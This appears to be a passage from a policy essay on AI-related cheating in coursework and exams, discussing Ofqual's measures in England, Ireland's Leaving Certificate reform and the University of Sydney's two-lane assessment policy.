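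The case for ending unsupervised online exams is strong because they have the time pressure and artificial tasks of an exam without its security. The think tank's wish to make every assessment method AI-proof, as The Spectator Australia describes it, goes too far. Taken literally, it would rule out graded projects in which students are supposed to use AI.

A third proposal is to put more information about assessment methods on transcripts. This would cost little and address the problem that program-level assessment does not solve. An employer would learn much more from "Statistics II: B, 70% supervised" than from "Statistics II: B". Universities might resist because the change would make weak courses easy to spot, though this is also a reason to adopt it.

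### Coursework in English schools

In England, the exam regulator, Ofqual, and the exam boards decide how much coursework counts towards GCSEs and A levels, rather than schools. Heart's *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026) reports that Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 of growing concern about AI in subjects such as A-level history and English, where coursework counts for up to 20%. At that weight, a pupil whose own coursework deserves 50 out of 100 but who hands in a model's work worth 85 gains seven marks out of 100 overall, which could easily raise the final grade.

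Bauckham then wrote to the exam boards to ask them to strengthen their approach to preventing AI misuse, as explained in *We all must do more to prevent AI coursework cheating*. Ofqual's *Senior leadership team briefing pack* (2026), from 9 March, tells schools to find out which of their subjects include coursework, brief their staff and warn pupils. It tells teachers who suspect AI use to ask the pupil to explain the work and how they did it. The pack also lists penalties from 2025, including 1,125 cases in which a student lost a whole GCSE or A level and nearly 2,000 in which they lost marks. Those figures cover breaches of assessment rules in general, so they don't show how common AI cheating is.

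Ofqual's approach relies on teachers knowing their pupils, which is more reasonable in a class of 20 than in a lecture course of 300. But even teachers who know their pupils have little reason to look for problems when their schools depend on the results, as controlled assessment showed. Pupils may not confide in them either. *Student AI confessions prompted rethink, says Bauckham* (Chowen, 2026) reports that pupils admitted to Bauckham that they used AI but were too afraid to tell their teachers. Ofqual's *Talking to students about AI in coursework* (2026) notes that some pupils may hand in coursework without ever discussing with a teacher what is acceptable.

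Ofqual has focused more on new coursework than on cutting existing coursework. Dyson (2026), in *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI*, reports that Bauckham promised "far, far more scrutiny" for written coursework in reformed qualifications, ahead of the 2027 launch of the first V Levels, a new vocational qualification. Ofqual also plans to assess the exam boards' policies on AI cheating. In November, Tes' *Ofqual* (2026) reported another warning from Bauckham that pupils who use AI without disclosing it could lose an entire qualification. Harsher warnings may deter some pupils, but they don't help teachers identify those who still use AI undisclosed.

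Ireland has been moving in the opposite direction. Its school-leaving exam, the Leaving Certificate, traditionally depended heavily on written papers in June. Under a reform that began in September 2025, projects and other work outside the written exam count for at least 40% of the marks in revised subjects, which include biology, chemistry and physics. The reform aims to reduce the pressure of the final exams and assess a wider range of skills. Teachers' unions have objected, partly because of AI. The State Examinations Commission marks the projects, so teachers don't grade their own pupils, but its examiners are even less able than teachers to tell who wrote the work.

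When a project counts for 40% of the total, one that deserves 50 but gets 85 adds 14 undeserved marks, twice as many as in the English example. Ireland has good reasons for wanting practical investigation in a science course. It could keep the investigation and also have pupils interpret new results from a similar experiment under supervision, with some of the project's marks depending on how well they do.

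### Whether two lanes are too crude

When a rule has only two categories, assessments in the same category can differ in how secure they are. Sydney's framework counts a final exam on the university's own computers as secure. It also counts an essay written in class over three sessions as secure, although students can consult a model between sessions. A tutor who has discussed an essay with a student every week knows something about who wrote it, yet the essay counts as open, as does one by a student the tutor doesn't know. Guy Curtis would use that kind of knowledge to enforce limits on AI in a middle category.

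The best reply is that the two lanes are a rule about what teachers can demand, and don't have to define what counts as evidence of understanding. A tutor can still consider the weekly discussions when advising a student or writing a reference. But a university with thousands of courses can't check whether each tutor knows the students, and teachers who prefer not to change their ordinary take-home essays would soon move them into a middle category. For a small seminar, the two lanes are probably too crude, and turning one of the weekly discussions into a short graded oral exam would solve the problem with little extra work.

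Universities need different levels of security within the secure lane, because a first-year test doesn't need to be as secure as a licensing exam. Sydney partly recognises this by making its Examinations Office responsible for final exams and leaving class tasks to trained teaching staff.

### When open work counts for less

The more serious objection is that students will neglect open work if it no longer affects their grade. Sydney says open tasks should carry some marks because marks motivate students, and it suggests weighting tasks by the effort they require, which would usually favour open work. Yet in the same document it reports that some disciplines may make open work pass/fail. Weighting open work heavily encourages students to hand something in, but it also increases the reward for handing in a model's work and makes the final grade less accurate.

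The University of Sydney also argues that students who skip the learning in open tasks will fail the secure ones. Many will, but they may not expect to. Akbar and colleagues describe a programming course with 700 students that introduced an open-ended final project. Failure rates on its in-person tests rose, and the teacher thought students had "deluded themselves into thinking they were learning". Chinese pupils likewise outsourced their homework even though an entrance exam would decide their future.

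A distant exam therefore isn't enough. A supervised task has more effect if it comes soon after the open one and depends directly on it, as the supervised rewriting tasks in the Illinois programming course did. A history teacher could have students answer a new objection to their essay's thesis in class, a few days after they hand the essay in. Students then have a reason to do the open work themselves, even if it carries few marks or none.

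### Evidence that these designs work

Nobody has yet shown that a two-lane policy makes grades more valid. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say that Bath's version has made its assessments more resilient, but they give no data. Similar rules are popular among universities, but that may be partly because administrators copy one another.

The indirect evidence supports some parts of the design better than others. A must-pass exam certainly prevents coursework from making up for a failed exam, because this follows from how the grade is calculated. Chirikov's finding that grades rose mainly where homework counted for more supports giving unsupervised work less weight. The Illinois programming course offers some support for pairing open work with supervised tasks, though it changed several things at once. Using only one supervised check per outcome across a whole degree would save universities the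 most money, but the claim that this is enough has the least support.

The University of Sydney could test this policy by comparing degrees that are redesigned early with those redesigned later. It reclassified thousands of assessments in 2025 and is redesigning its degrees at different speeds. If the policy works, marks from secure tasks should predict how students do in later supervised courses better than the old mixed marks did, and students from redesigned degrees should do at least as well on the same supervised questions as earlier students did. Exam boards in England could start sooner, because they already have coursework and exam marks for the same pupils from before and after ChatGPT's release.
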